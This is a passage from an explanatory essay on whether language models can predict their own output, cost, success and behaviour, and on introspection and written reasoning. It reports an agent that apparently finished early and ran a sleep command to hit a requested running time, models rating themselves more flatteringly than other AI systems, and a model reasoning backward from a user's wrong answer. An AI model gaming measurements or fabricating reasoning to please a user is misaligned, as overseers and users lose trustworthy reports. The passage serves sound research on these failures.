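Predicting its own output is even harder for an agent, meaning a model that works on a task by running programs, reading files and deciding what to do next. Its later output depends on what the programs return and what the files contain. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimate how many tokens they would use to fix each of 500 real software problems. The models could inspect the code first, which made the task easier than predicting from the prompt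 alone.

The correlation between estimated and actual token use was at most 0.39, where 1 would be perfect, and every model tended to underestimate. No forecast could have been very accurate, though, because when the same agent tried the same problem four times, its largest run typically used about twice as many tokens as its smallest. *TokenCast* (2026) forecasts the total from what the agent has done so far instead of asking a model for an estimate.

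Agents could also revise their own forecasts as they work. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded complete runs by five models, then replayed each run up to every turn and asked the model to give a range for the remaining cost or say that the task was impossible. The tasks were a box-pushing puzzle, web-style research questions, software problems and managing a warehouse. In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models guessed too low more often than too high. For software problems, the true cost fell within Claude Opus 4.7's range 30.3% of the time and within GPT-5.2's 44.3%.

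The models also recognised failure late. In runs that would fail, they still considered the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Still, stopping whenever a model declared the task impossible would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

Models tend to overestimate how long they will take, even though they underestimate how many tokens they will use. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three recent agents, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, on 222 tasks, and they mostly overestimated their time. *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) points out that a model receives tokens and cannot directly perceive elapsed time. It may base its estimate on how long a person would need, which would explain why its time and token estimates err in opposite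 directions.

An agent can also make its stated running time accurate by controlling when it stops. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko gave the agents a clock and asked them to work for set periods, from about a minute to 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra was typically off by a factor of 1.2, and Fable 5.1 by a factor of 2.9. Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. When the researchers asked the agents to work 16 times as long on the same task, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable 1.9 times as long.

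Astra's accuracy doesn't show that it knew how long the work would take. In 14 of the 158 runs the researchers reviewed, it appeared to finish the work and then ran a sleep command.

### Whether it will succeed

Models nearly always overestimate how well they will do on a task before they start it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 short programming tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning so that the models could not solve a task there before giving their estimate. All the models were overconfident on average.

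A model can be overconfident and still know which tasks are harder for it. Researchers measure this with a score called AUROC. If $s$ is the confidence on a randomly chosen success and $f$ the confidence on a randomly chosen failure, the score is

$$P(s > f) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(s = f)$$

A model that gives every task the same probability of success scores 0.5, and one that is always more confident about the tasks it succeeds at than the ones it fails scores 1. Most of the models that Barkan and colleagues tested scored above 0.5. Newer Claude models were less overconfident than older ones and better at distinguishing the tasks they would succeed at from the ones they would fail, but the GPT and Llama models showed no such trend.

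Harder tasks produced larger errors. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, used 100 software problems that required changes to several files. A copy of each model could read the code but not run it, and estimated whether an agent using the same model would succeed:

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
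| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 35% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 22% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 27% | 0.64 |

Seeing the completed solution didn't help any of the three models, and their AUROCs were slightly lower, although the differences could be due to chance. As with word counts, much of the difficulty seems to be in judging the work, whether or not the model has done it yet.

Some models learn from failure. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine contracts in turn. Each contract paid $1 if the model solved a task and cost it $1 if it failed, and the tasks were chosen so that the model could solve half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. Both models decided sensibly given their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high.

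The newest models still overestimate how well they will do. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices, such as finding bread and eating it. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would meet nearly all of a task's requirements, and they lowered their forecasts as they went along. They couldn't have foreseen some of the failures, because the researchers secretly made things go wrong in about half the runs, for example by making the agent drop an object.

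The models' confidence before starting the household tasks helped predict whether they would succeed, with AUROC scores between 0.72 and 0.87, well above those on the software problems. But the household tasks ranged from a single gesture to long sequences of actions, which made likely failures easier to identify, so the higher scores don't show that newer models are better at assessing their own abilities.

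### What it would do

Developers would also like to ask a model how it would behave in situations they can't easily test. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with their measured behaviour in nine evaluations, on topics such as lying under pressure, misusing tools and giving in to users. One evaluation measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, for each exam subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions didn't help identify the subjects in which it actually did this.

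Across all the models and evaluations, the correlation between predicted and measured rates was 0.04 when a model had only a description of the situation, 0.19 when it also saw its own record in related situations, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions. The correlation was 0.28 when researchers showed models the same questions but asked them about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about themselves, so the models seemed to be describing how AI systems usually behave.

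Models gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models given only the description estimated their own rate to be 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were not detectably better than smaller models at describing themselves, but the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

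These poor results don't contradict the successes of Binder and colleagues. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that when a model answers a single prompt, the answer's properties are present in that forward pass, and training can teach the model to report them. A rate, such as how often the model gives in to users across hundreds of conversations, isn't present in any single pass. When Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, the models learned to predict some of these rates, but the training also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described the models as they were before the training.

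Even watching what a model does is a poor guide to what it will do in slightly different situations. When Blandfort and Pawar generated new scenarios from the same descriptions, the model's behaviour in them had a correlation of only 0.14 with its behaviour in the original tests. Its behaviour evidently depends on details that a general description leaves out, and a model that has only the description can't take them into account.

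## Does a model predict itself by consulting its own internal state?

Binder and colleagues showed that a trained model can predict its own short answers better than another model can predict them, but they did not show where this advantage comes from.

One suggested explanation is that the model silently simulates its own answer. Asked for the second letter of the country it would name after "Laos, Peru, Fiji", it may first arrive at "Togo" in its hidden states, as it would when answering, and then find the "o".

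The model may instead have relied on general knowledge. It might know how language models tend to continue such lists, or have learned from its training examples which countries it usually names. It would then be predicting itself the way an outsider would.

GPT-4o's advantage in predicting itself could also come from similarity. When asked to predict any model, GPT-4o might start from the answer it would give by default. It would then predict Llama correctly whenever Llama gives that answer, and predict itself correctly more often, because its own answers match its default more often than another model's do.

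Cross-prediction, in which one model predicts another's output, tests whether general knowledge is enough to make the prediction. To test whether similarity between models is enough, researchers need a near twin, such as the same network trained again from a different random starting point. If a model's predictions fit its twin as well as they fit itself, they contain nothing specific to that model. Researchers can also edit the hidden state without changing the text to test whether the model's prediction depends on that state.

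A model can fail the near-twin test and still be predicting itself by silent simulation. If it silently works out its answer, "Togo", and reports the letter "o", it has used its own computation, but its prediction will also be right about a twin that answers "Togo".

### Judgements about language

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) ran the near-twin test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Some were versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in their random starting point.

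The researchers measured each model's preference between two sentences, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps", in two ways. The direct measure $D$ is the difference between the log probabilities that the model gives to the sentences:

$$D = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

For the other measure, $M$, they asked the model which sentence was better English, or whether each was acceptable, and compared the probabilities of its possible replies. They then calculated the correlation $r$ between model A's replies and model B's probabilities, for every pair of models. In simplified form, their analysis fits

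$$r(M_A, D_B) = a + b\, s_{AB} + c\,[A = B]$$

Here $s_{AB}$ is the similarity between the two models' probabilities, and the last bracket is 1 if A and B are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models consulted their own probabilities when answering, $c$ would be positive.

Similarity had a clear effect, but there was no sign of a positive $c$. On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed, a model's replies matched the probabilities of very similar models about as well as they matched its own. A second experiment, in which the models chose between two words to continue a text, gave the same result for Wikipedia, news articles, nonsense sentences and random sequences of words.

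Even within a single model, the correlation between replies and probabilities for the sentence pairs never exceeded 0.25. Models therefore seem to judge grammar using something other than the probabilities they write with. But the questions were about which sentence or word was better, not which one the model would write, so a model could answer them well without considering what it would write. Song and colleagues also gave their models no training in the task, whereas Binder and colleagues' models did well only after training. The study is therefore good evidence that models don't consult their own probabilities by default when they judge language, but weaker evidence about whether they could learn to.

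### Guessing the temperature

A model can correctly report something about itself just by reading its own output. Comşa and Shanahan had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge from the sentence whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a minimal form of introspection.

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like waking up, reading a thermometer that someone else used on you, and announcing that you have a fever. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same or less computation.

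Researchers tested two GPT-4 models and two Gemini models at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always said their temperature was high when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence, and low when it asked for a factual one. In a second test, which used only sentences written at clearly low or clearly high temperatures, the models judged the temperature of their own sentences no better than chance, and no better than other models did.

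However, temperature affects only the random draw outside the network, so a model has to infer it from the tokens the program picked. A model could still have an advantage, because it could compare each token with the probability it had given that token. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found in *From Simulation to Enaction* that Llama-3.1-70B represents how surprising the latest token was, given its own earlier predictions. If the GPT and Gemini models have similar information, they didn't use it well when asked about their temperature.

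The definition proposed by Song, Lederman and colleagues may also exclude silent simulation, because an outsider can get "Togo" by sending the model the original prompt, which takes about as much computation as asking for a prediction. Yet their paper cites the results of Binder and colleagues as evidence of privileged access.

### Would a different prompt have changed the answer?

Two studies trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict themselves and each other, and reached opposite conclusions. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found that each model was better at predicting itself.

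In one of their tasks, the target model answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint such as "Hint: B". The predictor had to say whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and to what. In another task, the researchers used activation patching on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of", replacing a hidden state with the one from "Rome is the capital of". The predictor had to say whether this would change the next word, and to what. The table shows how often the predictor got the complete answer right.

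| Task | Target | Target predicts itself | Other model predicts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removing a hint | Qwen | 83.4% | 58.1% |
| Patching a hidden state | Qwen | 64.0% | 54.1% |
| Patching a hidden state | Llama | 48.6% | 41.7% |

Without training, Qwen scored 8.9% on hints and 5.0% on patching, so whatever access it had to its internal state helped little until it learned the task.

Li and colleagues also gave models features from inside Llama-3.1-8B and trained them to describe the kind of text that activates each one. On a scale from 0 to 100, Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 and Qwen 70.3. Closely related models did just as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself, as the similarity explanation predicts. The earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 63.9, which rose to 74.1 when the researchers first trained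 a mapping between the two models' internal vectors.

The researchers attribute these results to similarity between the models' hidden states, but still count the results as privileged access. They didn't report near-twin comparisons for hints or patching, where the advantages were larger. In the patching task, they also trained Qwen without giving it the replacement state. Its score fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, which was still higher than Llama's score with that state. Much of Qwen's advantage therefore seems to come from knowledge of how it completes such sentences, and much less from reading the specific state it had to explain.

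Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested a broader range of behaviour. They had an AI system search a model's responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for something unexpected, then edit the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a short piece of code returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. When the system renamed the code's variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

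The researchers turned such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change the behaviour. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15 points. They trained Qwen and Llama on 23,944 questions about Qwen, and fresh copies of both on the same number about Llama. They then tested the trained models on well over 1,000 new questions about each target.

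Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. All four trained predictors matched or came close to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no special training and saw only the conversation. So the training taught the models something about their behaviour, but apparently only what an outsider could also learn.

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs from that of Li and colleagues. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that models need more data on such varied behaviour before private information becomes useful. The results might also differ because silent simulation is feasible only in the hint task. There, the model only has to work out the single token it would write without the hint, which may fit into one forward pass. Karvonen and colleagues ask about behaviour in much longer responses, where the answers depend on rates over repeated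 samples, and a model can't silently simulate 30 responses.

But this doesn't explain why Binder and colleagues found no self-prediction advantage when they asked models whether hints would influence their answers. That study used GPT-4o and Llama 70B, so the difference could come from the models or the details of the task.

Another experiment by Karvonen and colleagues suggests that the useful information may be hard to find in the hidden states. They gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading Gemma's states, including the natural language autoencoders used to find "rabbit" in Claude. Opus's AUROC was 0.814 without the tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. If the state contains information about what the model is doing but not what it would do with another prompt, even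 perfect access to the state wouldn't help much with these questions.

### Explaining an answer

A model might also reveal private information when it explains an answer it has given. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanations helped other models predict its answers to similar questions. They used 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, and 7,000 pairs of similar questions. In one task, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained why. Five other models then predicted, with and without the explanation, how it would judge a patient who differed in at most two details.

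If $A_0$ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and $A_1$ their accuracy with it, the measure is

$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanation produces. If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, or 30%. The models' own explanations produced gains of 11.0% to 36.5%.

Any sensible explanation might help, though, whichever model writes it, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced larger gains in all five families. The advantage ranged from 1.7 percentage points for Gemma 3 to 4.3 for GPT-5. If accuracy starts at 70%, a 3-point advantage on this measure means about one extra correct prediction in a hundred.

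The effect is small but consistent, and part of it may come from written reasoning. Most of the models could reason in tokens before they answered, and the outside model never saw that reasoning. The Gemma models didn't reason first and still had an advantage, which suggests that written reasoning doesn't account for the whole effect. But the replacement explanations always came from another model family, so the comparison didn't include a closely similar model, and similarity could account for the rest.

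An explanation can also be badly wrong about what drove the answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but when the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

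### Noticing a planted concept

None of these studies changed a model's hidden state to see whether its report about itself changed too. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with several Claude models. Lindsey interprets the earlier self-prediction results as showing that a model has privileged access to the concepts it has learned, but not that it is aware of its own processing. He counts a report as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes, and does so internally rather than by inference from the model's own output. The model must also represent the state as its own, not just become more likely to produce a particular word. Lindsey acknowledges that he has only indirect evidence for this last condition.

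To get a direction for a concept such as "bread", he recorded Claude's hidden state at the end of "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average state for other words. He then told Claude that researchers might inject a thought into its network, added the direction to its hidden states, and asked whether it noticed anything.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. To succeed, it had to say that it detected a thought before the concept word appeared in its reply, and then name the concept correctly. The standard Claude models never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. The injections also didn't make Claude say yes more often to unrelated questions, so they weren't just pushing it toward agreement. In one failed trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", Claude denied detecting anything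 but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Later work has confirmed that models can detect injections, but researchers disagree about what this means. According to *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Vogel repeated the result with an open Qwen model, and Rivera and Africa trained another model to detect 95.5% of injections without false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald argue that models notice something unusual but can't reliably say what it is, and often guess common words. *Can LLMs Introspect?* accepts that the detection may be accurate but questions whether it involves any representation of the model's own state, since a model could report an irregularity much as it might report a strange word in a text.

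*Latent Introspection* suggests that the network may detect more than the 20% rate indicates. In its tests on Qwen, signs of detection were stronger in the middle layers than in the final ones, so some of the signal never reached the answer. The results also depend heavily on the prompt. Giving Llama-70B a document about introspection in language models lowered its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, although the same kind of document had helped Qwen.

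### Did you mean to say that?

Lindsey came closer to asking a model what it was going to say in his experiment on intended outputs. He showed Claude a sentence and asked which word came to mind, but inserted a randomly chosen word, such as "bread", as Claude's reply. He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude usually said it was an accident.

He then added the direction for "bread" to Claude's hidden states while it read the original sentence, before the inserted reply. The visible conversation stayed the same, but Claude was now more likely to say that it had meant to say "bread", and it made up a reason why the word had come to mind. Over 50 combinations of sentence and word, this significantly reduced how often Opus 4.1 called the reply an accident. The reductions were largest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and smaller in many of the other Claude models.

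Several controls make this result more convincing. Lindsey compared the effect with that of adding an unrelated concept, to check that the disturbance alone didn't cause it. Adding "bread" later, while Claude was reading the question about whether it had meant the inserted reply, didn't have a similar effect. He also measured whether Claude could still copy out the original sentence, to check that the injection hadn't replaced what Claude had read.

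So when Claude judges whether it meant to write a word, it uses what the network computed before the word appeared as well as the text. Lindsey calls this stored computation a prior intention and suggests that certain attention heads may compare it with the output. The injection worked best just over halfway through the network, while detecting planted thoughts worked best about two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

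But the experiment doesn't show that Claude normally has an intention to consult, because Lindsey supplied the relevant state himself. The injected direction might also make bread seem relevant to the sentence, in which case Claude would be judging that the word fits rather than remembering a plan to say it. Claude is also asked about the word only after it is in the text, and recognising whether "bread" matches a stored state is easier than naming the word in advance, which self-prediction requires.

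Asvin G. and Lindsey tried a similar test on Llama-3.1-70B using states the model itself had produced. One prompt asked it to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and a matching prompt asked about haggis. When the researchers started the answer to the open prompt with "Haggis is", the model said that someone else had written the beginning. Across the five subjects where short insertions reliably led to this judgment, the model gave it a probability of 0.56 to 0.99.

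After the model had written its answer, they replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from the haggis prompt. The probability of the same verdict dropped below 0.01 for four of the five subjects and to 0.16 for the fifth. In the reverse test, where the model had freely chosen its topic, swapping in the keys and values from the specific prompt made it claim that someone had inserted its answer. This happened for all eight subjects at one or more of the points where they tried the swap.

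The researchers conclude that the model stores its intended topic in its states for the user's message and compares the answer with it. But later positions can read that message only through its keys and values, so replacing all of them with those from a prompt about haggis is almost the same as changing the question. "Haggis is" then looks like a natural start to the answer, and an essay on pizza looks like a mistake, whether or not the model ever intended to write about either. A better test would swap in the states from another open prompt that doesn't mention haggis but leads the model to choose it.

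## What do written plans, drafts and revision add?

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much a model can work out before it writes the next token. Writing down an intermediate result lets the model continue from it in the next pass. Writing also records the outcome of random sampling, so every later token can depend on it.

### How long a silent calculation can be

Suppose a prompt lists arrows between letters, such as A→F, F→C and C→K, and the model has to follow ten of them, starting at A, and name the letter it reaches. Each step depends on the one before. In the simplest method, the model finds F in one layer, C in a higher layer, and so on until it runs out of layers.

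Adding positions doesn't extend this chain, so with $D$ layers it can have only about $D$ dependent steps. When the model writes "F", the chain can start again from the bottom layer. After $T$ written tokens, its length can reach

$$T \times D$$

An 80-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a calculation up to 80,000 layers long, but with no more than 80 layers between one written result and the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 passes on at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state contains thousands of numbers.

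Some step-by-step calculations can be done in fewer rounds by working in parallel. To follow a chain of eight arrows, a network with enough positions to work in could combine the arrows in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in three rounds. Other calculations, such as playing out a long game in which each move depends on the whole board, seem to have no such shortcut. Some models get more maths problems right when the prompt puts filler, such as counting, between the question and the answer. The filler may give them more positions for parallel work, or it may just change how they respond to the question.

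Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to compare models on this. It builds on a Google DeepMind measure, the length of the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything people can interpret. If written tokens count as interpretable and hidden states don't, an ordinary model's layers determine its opaque depth, which stays the same however much the model writes. A model that fed its hidden states back into its bottom layer without turning them into tokens could have an opaque depth of $T \times D$.

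### Constant time per token

In *Position* (2024), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that a system that spends constant time on each token can't do principled reasoning "on its own". They compare language models to System 1, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking. In slides for the machine-learning conference ICML, Kambhampati adds that a model guesses the answer to an undecidable question (one of a kind that no program can always answer correctly) as quickly as the answer to a trivial one.

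The time per token is only approximately constant, because attention takes longer as the text grows. But it doesn't depend on how hard the question is, which is enough for the argument. If a yes-or-no question needs more dependent steps than the network can perform, a model that has to answer at once can only guess or rely on memorized information.

The argument is much weaker when the model can write before it answers. A reader of Cal Newport's *ChatGPT Can't Plan. This Matters* objected to the description of language models as incapable of iteration, because each token loops back as input for the next pass. A model can repeat this loop more times for a harder problem.

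The limit applies to what a model can work out between two tokens, not to the total it can produce. People sometimes extend the argument too far, to any task that needs more operations than the network performs on the prompt. For example, ten words can form a million six-word sequences if words can repeat, but a model listing them all would get at least one forward pass for each sequence.

The loop makes long reasoning possible but doesn't guarantee that it's correct, so experiments are needed to find out whether models reason well. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), these models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it so that a program could check every step. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a system with constant time per token can only guess. But the checking program may have caught many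 mistakes, and Kambhampati and colleagues were talking about what a model can do "on its own".

### What an outline changes

With an outline $z$, the probability of a finished text $y$ given the prompt $c$ is

$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_z P(z \mid c)\, P(y \mid z, c)$$

The chain rule guarantees that some model that writes without an outline could produce the same texts with the same probabilities as one that writes an outline first. An outline can still help a real model, because it lets the model make an important choice before writing anything that depends on that choice.

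A model writing a detective story without an outline may lean toward the gardener as the culprit when it writes the first clue. But it has not yet sampled a choice of culprit, and its leaning can change as the text grows. If an outline names the gardener, the model can attend to that name when it generates each later token. It can also use many tokens to check that the gardener had a motive and could have reached the house.

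In the research on secret choices, the best-controlled evidence that written notes help comes from Hangman. Baldelli and colleagues found that models were far more consistent about their secret word when they could read their earlier private notes. The notes helped because the word was an arbitrary choice that had to stay the same over several turns, as the culprit in a story does.

The quality of an outline is limited by the model that writes it. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* compared small language models that summarised long stories with and without a plan, and found that planning did not significantly improve the quality or accuracy of the summaries. The models mostly kept to their plans, but the plans contained invented details about as often as the summaries did. Planning may help less with summarising than with most kinds of writing, though, because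 the source text already supplies the order of events.

Committing to a plan can even make the result worse. Suppose a model writes a good text 90% of the time from a workable outline and 30% of the time from a bad one, compared with 70% without an outline. If a share $q$ of its outlines are workable, outlining helps only when

$$0.9q + 0.3(1-q) > 0.7$$

which means that more than two-thirds of the outlines must be workable. A model that writes end to end can adjust to what it has written so far, while one that follows a bad outline may keep returning to it.

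### Drafts and revision

A draft gives the model the exact words, which an outline can't. When a model first writes the opening line of a couplet, it hasn't yet written the last word of the second line. If a draft of the couplet is already in the text, the model can attend to the draft's last word while it rewrites the first line.

A draft is especially useful for controlling length, which models misjudge both before and after writing. An ordinary program can count the draft's words and give the model the number to cut.

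Revision helps only if the model, or something else, can tell which drafts need it. Let $p$ be the chance that a draft is acceptable and $p'$ the chance that a rewrite is. Suppose the reviser rewrites a bad draft with probability $d$ and a good one with probability $f$. One round of revision then changes the share of acceptable texts by

$$(1-p)\,d\,p' \;-\; p\,f\,(1-p')$$

The first term counts bad drafts that become good, and the second counts good drafts that become bad. If $p$ and $p'$ are both 0.6 and the reviser rewrites half the bad drafts and a tenth of the good ones, the share of good drafts rises from 60% to about 70%. If it rewrites 30% of each, the two terms cancel and the share stays at 60%, however many drafts it goes through.

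Models often can't judge their own work well enough to benefit much, even when they can see the finished solution, as in the experiments by Kaddour and colleagues. For code, running a set of tests can replace part of this judgement by identifying the programs that fail. A long essay has no such test, so the gain from revising it depends much more on the model's own judgement. Similarly, taking back a step in written reasoning helps only if the model notices the mistake and then avoids making another.

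### Models that revise many positions at once

Diffusion language models such as DiffusionGemma revise as they write. At each step they can use positions on both sides of the one they are changing, so the end of a line can directly affect its beginning without a separate draft.

Filling in several positions at once has a cost. In the earlier example, "She works as" led to "an accountant" with probability 0.6, and to "a bookkeeper" or "a clerk" with a combined probability of 0.4. If a diffusion model draws the article and the noun independently in the same step, each with the correct probability, the chance that they don't match is

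$$0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

Some models can fill in several words in the same step. If "a clerk" and "an accountant" were about equally likely, and such a model chose the article and the noun independently, it would write "an clerk" or "a accountant" nearly half the time. It can fill in one word first, or correct a mismatch later, but either takes more steps. A left-to-right model avoids the problem because it chooses the article first and then a noun to fit.

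Whether diffusion models plan better than left-to-right models depends on the task. They clearly do better on star-shaped graphs, where they can start at the goal and fill in the difficult first step last. But left-to-right models also improved greatly on these graphs when they could write the path backward, so the advantage may come largely from the order of writing rather than from looking ahead better.

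DiffusionGemma predicts the length of its response early, which gives it one part of a plan, but this doesn't show that it chooses better words as a result. To find out, we would need to compare how diffusion and left-to-right models of similar size and training perform on long texts, and test whether changing an early decision about the ending also changes the words that lead up to it.

### When the answer appears in the reasoning

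A model writes its reasoning first and then uses it to produce the answer, as it would with an outline. But it might already have the answer and give it even without the reasoning. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* by interrupting models partway through their reasoning.

They used three versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which DeepSeek had made by training smaller Qwen models on a larger model's reasoning. The models solved 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, as well as translated problems from the AIME, a difficult American competition. An opening phrase in the right language kept each model from switching languages. The researchers cut the reasoning off after a given share of its sentences, from none to all of them, and made the model answer immediately.

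Without any reasoning, the models answered about 20% of the school problems correctly in a single attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese. Accuracy rose steadily as they were given more of their reasoning.

The researchers wanted to exclude cases where the model could copy the answer from its own text. Let $a(r)$ be the share of problems that the model solves after seeing a fraction $r$ of its reasoning, and let $g(r)$ be the share of those solved problems for which the correct answer is already visible. Their measure of latent reasoning is

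$$\int_0^1 a(r)\,\bigl(1 - g(r)\bigr)\,dr$$

For example, if a model that has seen half its reasoning solves 80% of the problems, and the answer is visible in a quarter of those, that cut contributes 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. The table compares the score with accuracy averaged over all the cuts.

| Model and problems | English accuracy | English latent score | Swahili accuracy | Swahili latent score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
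| 7B, school maths | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 32B, school maths | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 32B, competition maths | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The larger model gave more early correct answers, and both models did much better in English than in Swahili. On the competition problems, early answers almost disappeared in every language. This is consistent with the limit on silent calculation, since harder problems generally need longer chains of steps.

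Liu and colleagues' conclusion that written reasoning mainly brings out an answer the model has already computed is stronger than their results support. If it were true, accuracy without any written reasoning should have been close to accuracy with the full reasoning.

In computing the score, the researchers also check only whether the final answer is visible. Suppose a problem asks how many pencils are left when someone buys three boxes of 12 and gives away 7. If the researchers cut the reasoning after "3 × 12 = 36", the answer, 29, isn't in the text, but the model only has to subtract 7. The whole solution would count as latent reasoning, although the model had already written down the harder step. The score is therefore better evidence that models can finish the last steps without writing them down than that they knew the answer from the start.

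A low latent score can also be misleading, because a problem adds nothing more to the score once the answer appears in the written reasoning. A model that writes its answers early therefore gets a low score, even if it worked them out silently. Nemotron-32B, which has the same base model as the 32-billion-parameter R1 version but different further training, had the highest average accuracy in English on the school problems, at 0.88, but a latent score of only 0.11. It often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning.

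### Memory and language

Some early answers may come from memory, because the school problems have been public for years. Liu and colleagues took the problems that each model had solved without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts, and changed one number in each problem. Without reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model still gave the old answer in at least one of ten attempts on 32% of the English problems, compared with 20% when it could reason first. In about a tenth of cases, the old answer was still correct after the edit. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, the model solved 81% without reasoning and 99% with it.

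So the model does more than recognise the wording, and for most of the problems it does more than repeat a stored answer. But the researchers report how often it repeated the old answer, not how often it found the new one. In the remaining cases, it may have recalculated, or it may have got the problem wrong.

They also examined how the answer formed inside the network, using a method called the logit lens. They applied the network's final conversion step to the hidden state at each layer and recorded the rank of the correct answer's first token. For a given model, the rank changed from layer to layer in much the same way in every language. Hidden states for languages with a lot of training text, such as German and Chinese, were more similar to those for English than Telugu's were.

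Language models seem to do something similar to Yann LeCun's bilingual speaker, at least for simple sums, although he offered the speaker as a contrast with them. But the comparison shows only that the states and ranks are alike across languages. To show that the calculation itself is shared, the researchers would have to move a state from one language's run into another's and check that the answer changed accordingly.

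The effect of removing part of the reasoning can depend on which part is removed. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared the effects of cutting the first, middle or last part across 11 languages. Some models lost almost no accuracy and others lost a great deal, so we can't assume that a given model does or doesn't need its written steps.

### Steps that come after the answer

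Ashok and May's probes and GPT-5.2's forecasts of its own verdicts had already suggested that some information about a model's conclusion is often available before the model writes its reasoning.

Reasoning that the model didn't need can still be a genuine calculation, which may repeat or check a result the network has already computed. Reasoning is more worrying when the answer determines the steps. In Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a user asked for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down, and said they had got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. The attribution graph showed that Claude had obtained 0.8 by working backward from the user's 4.

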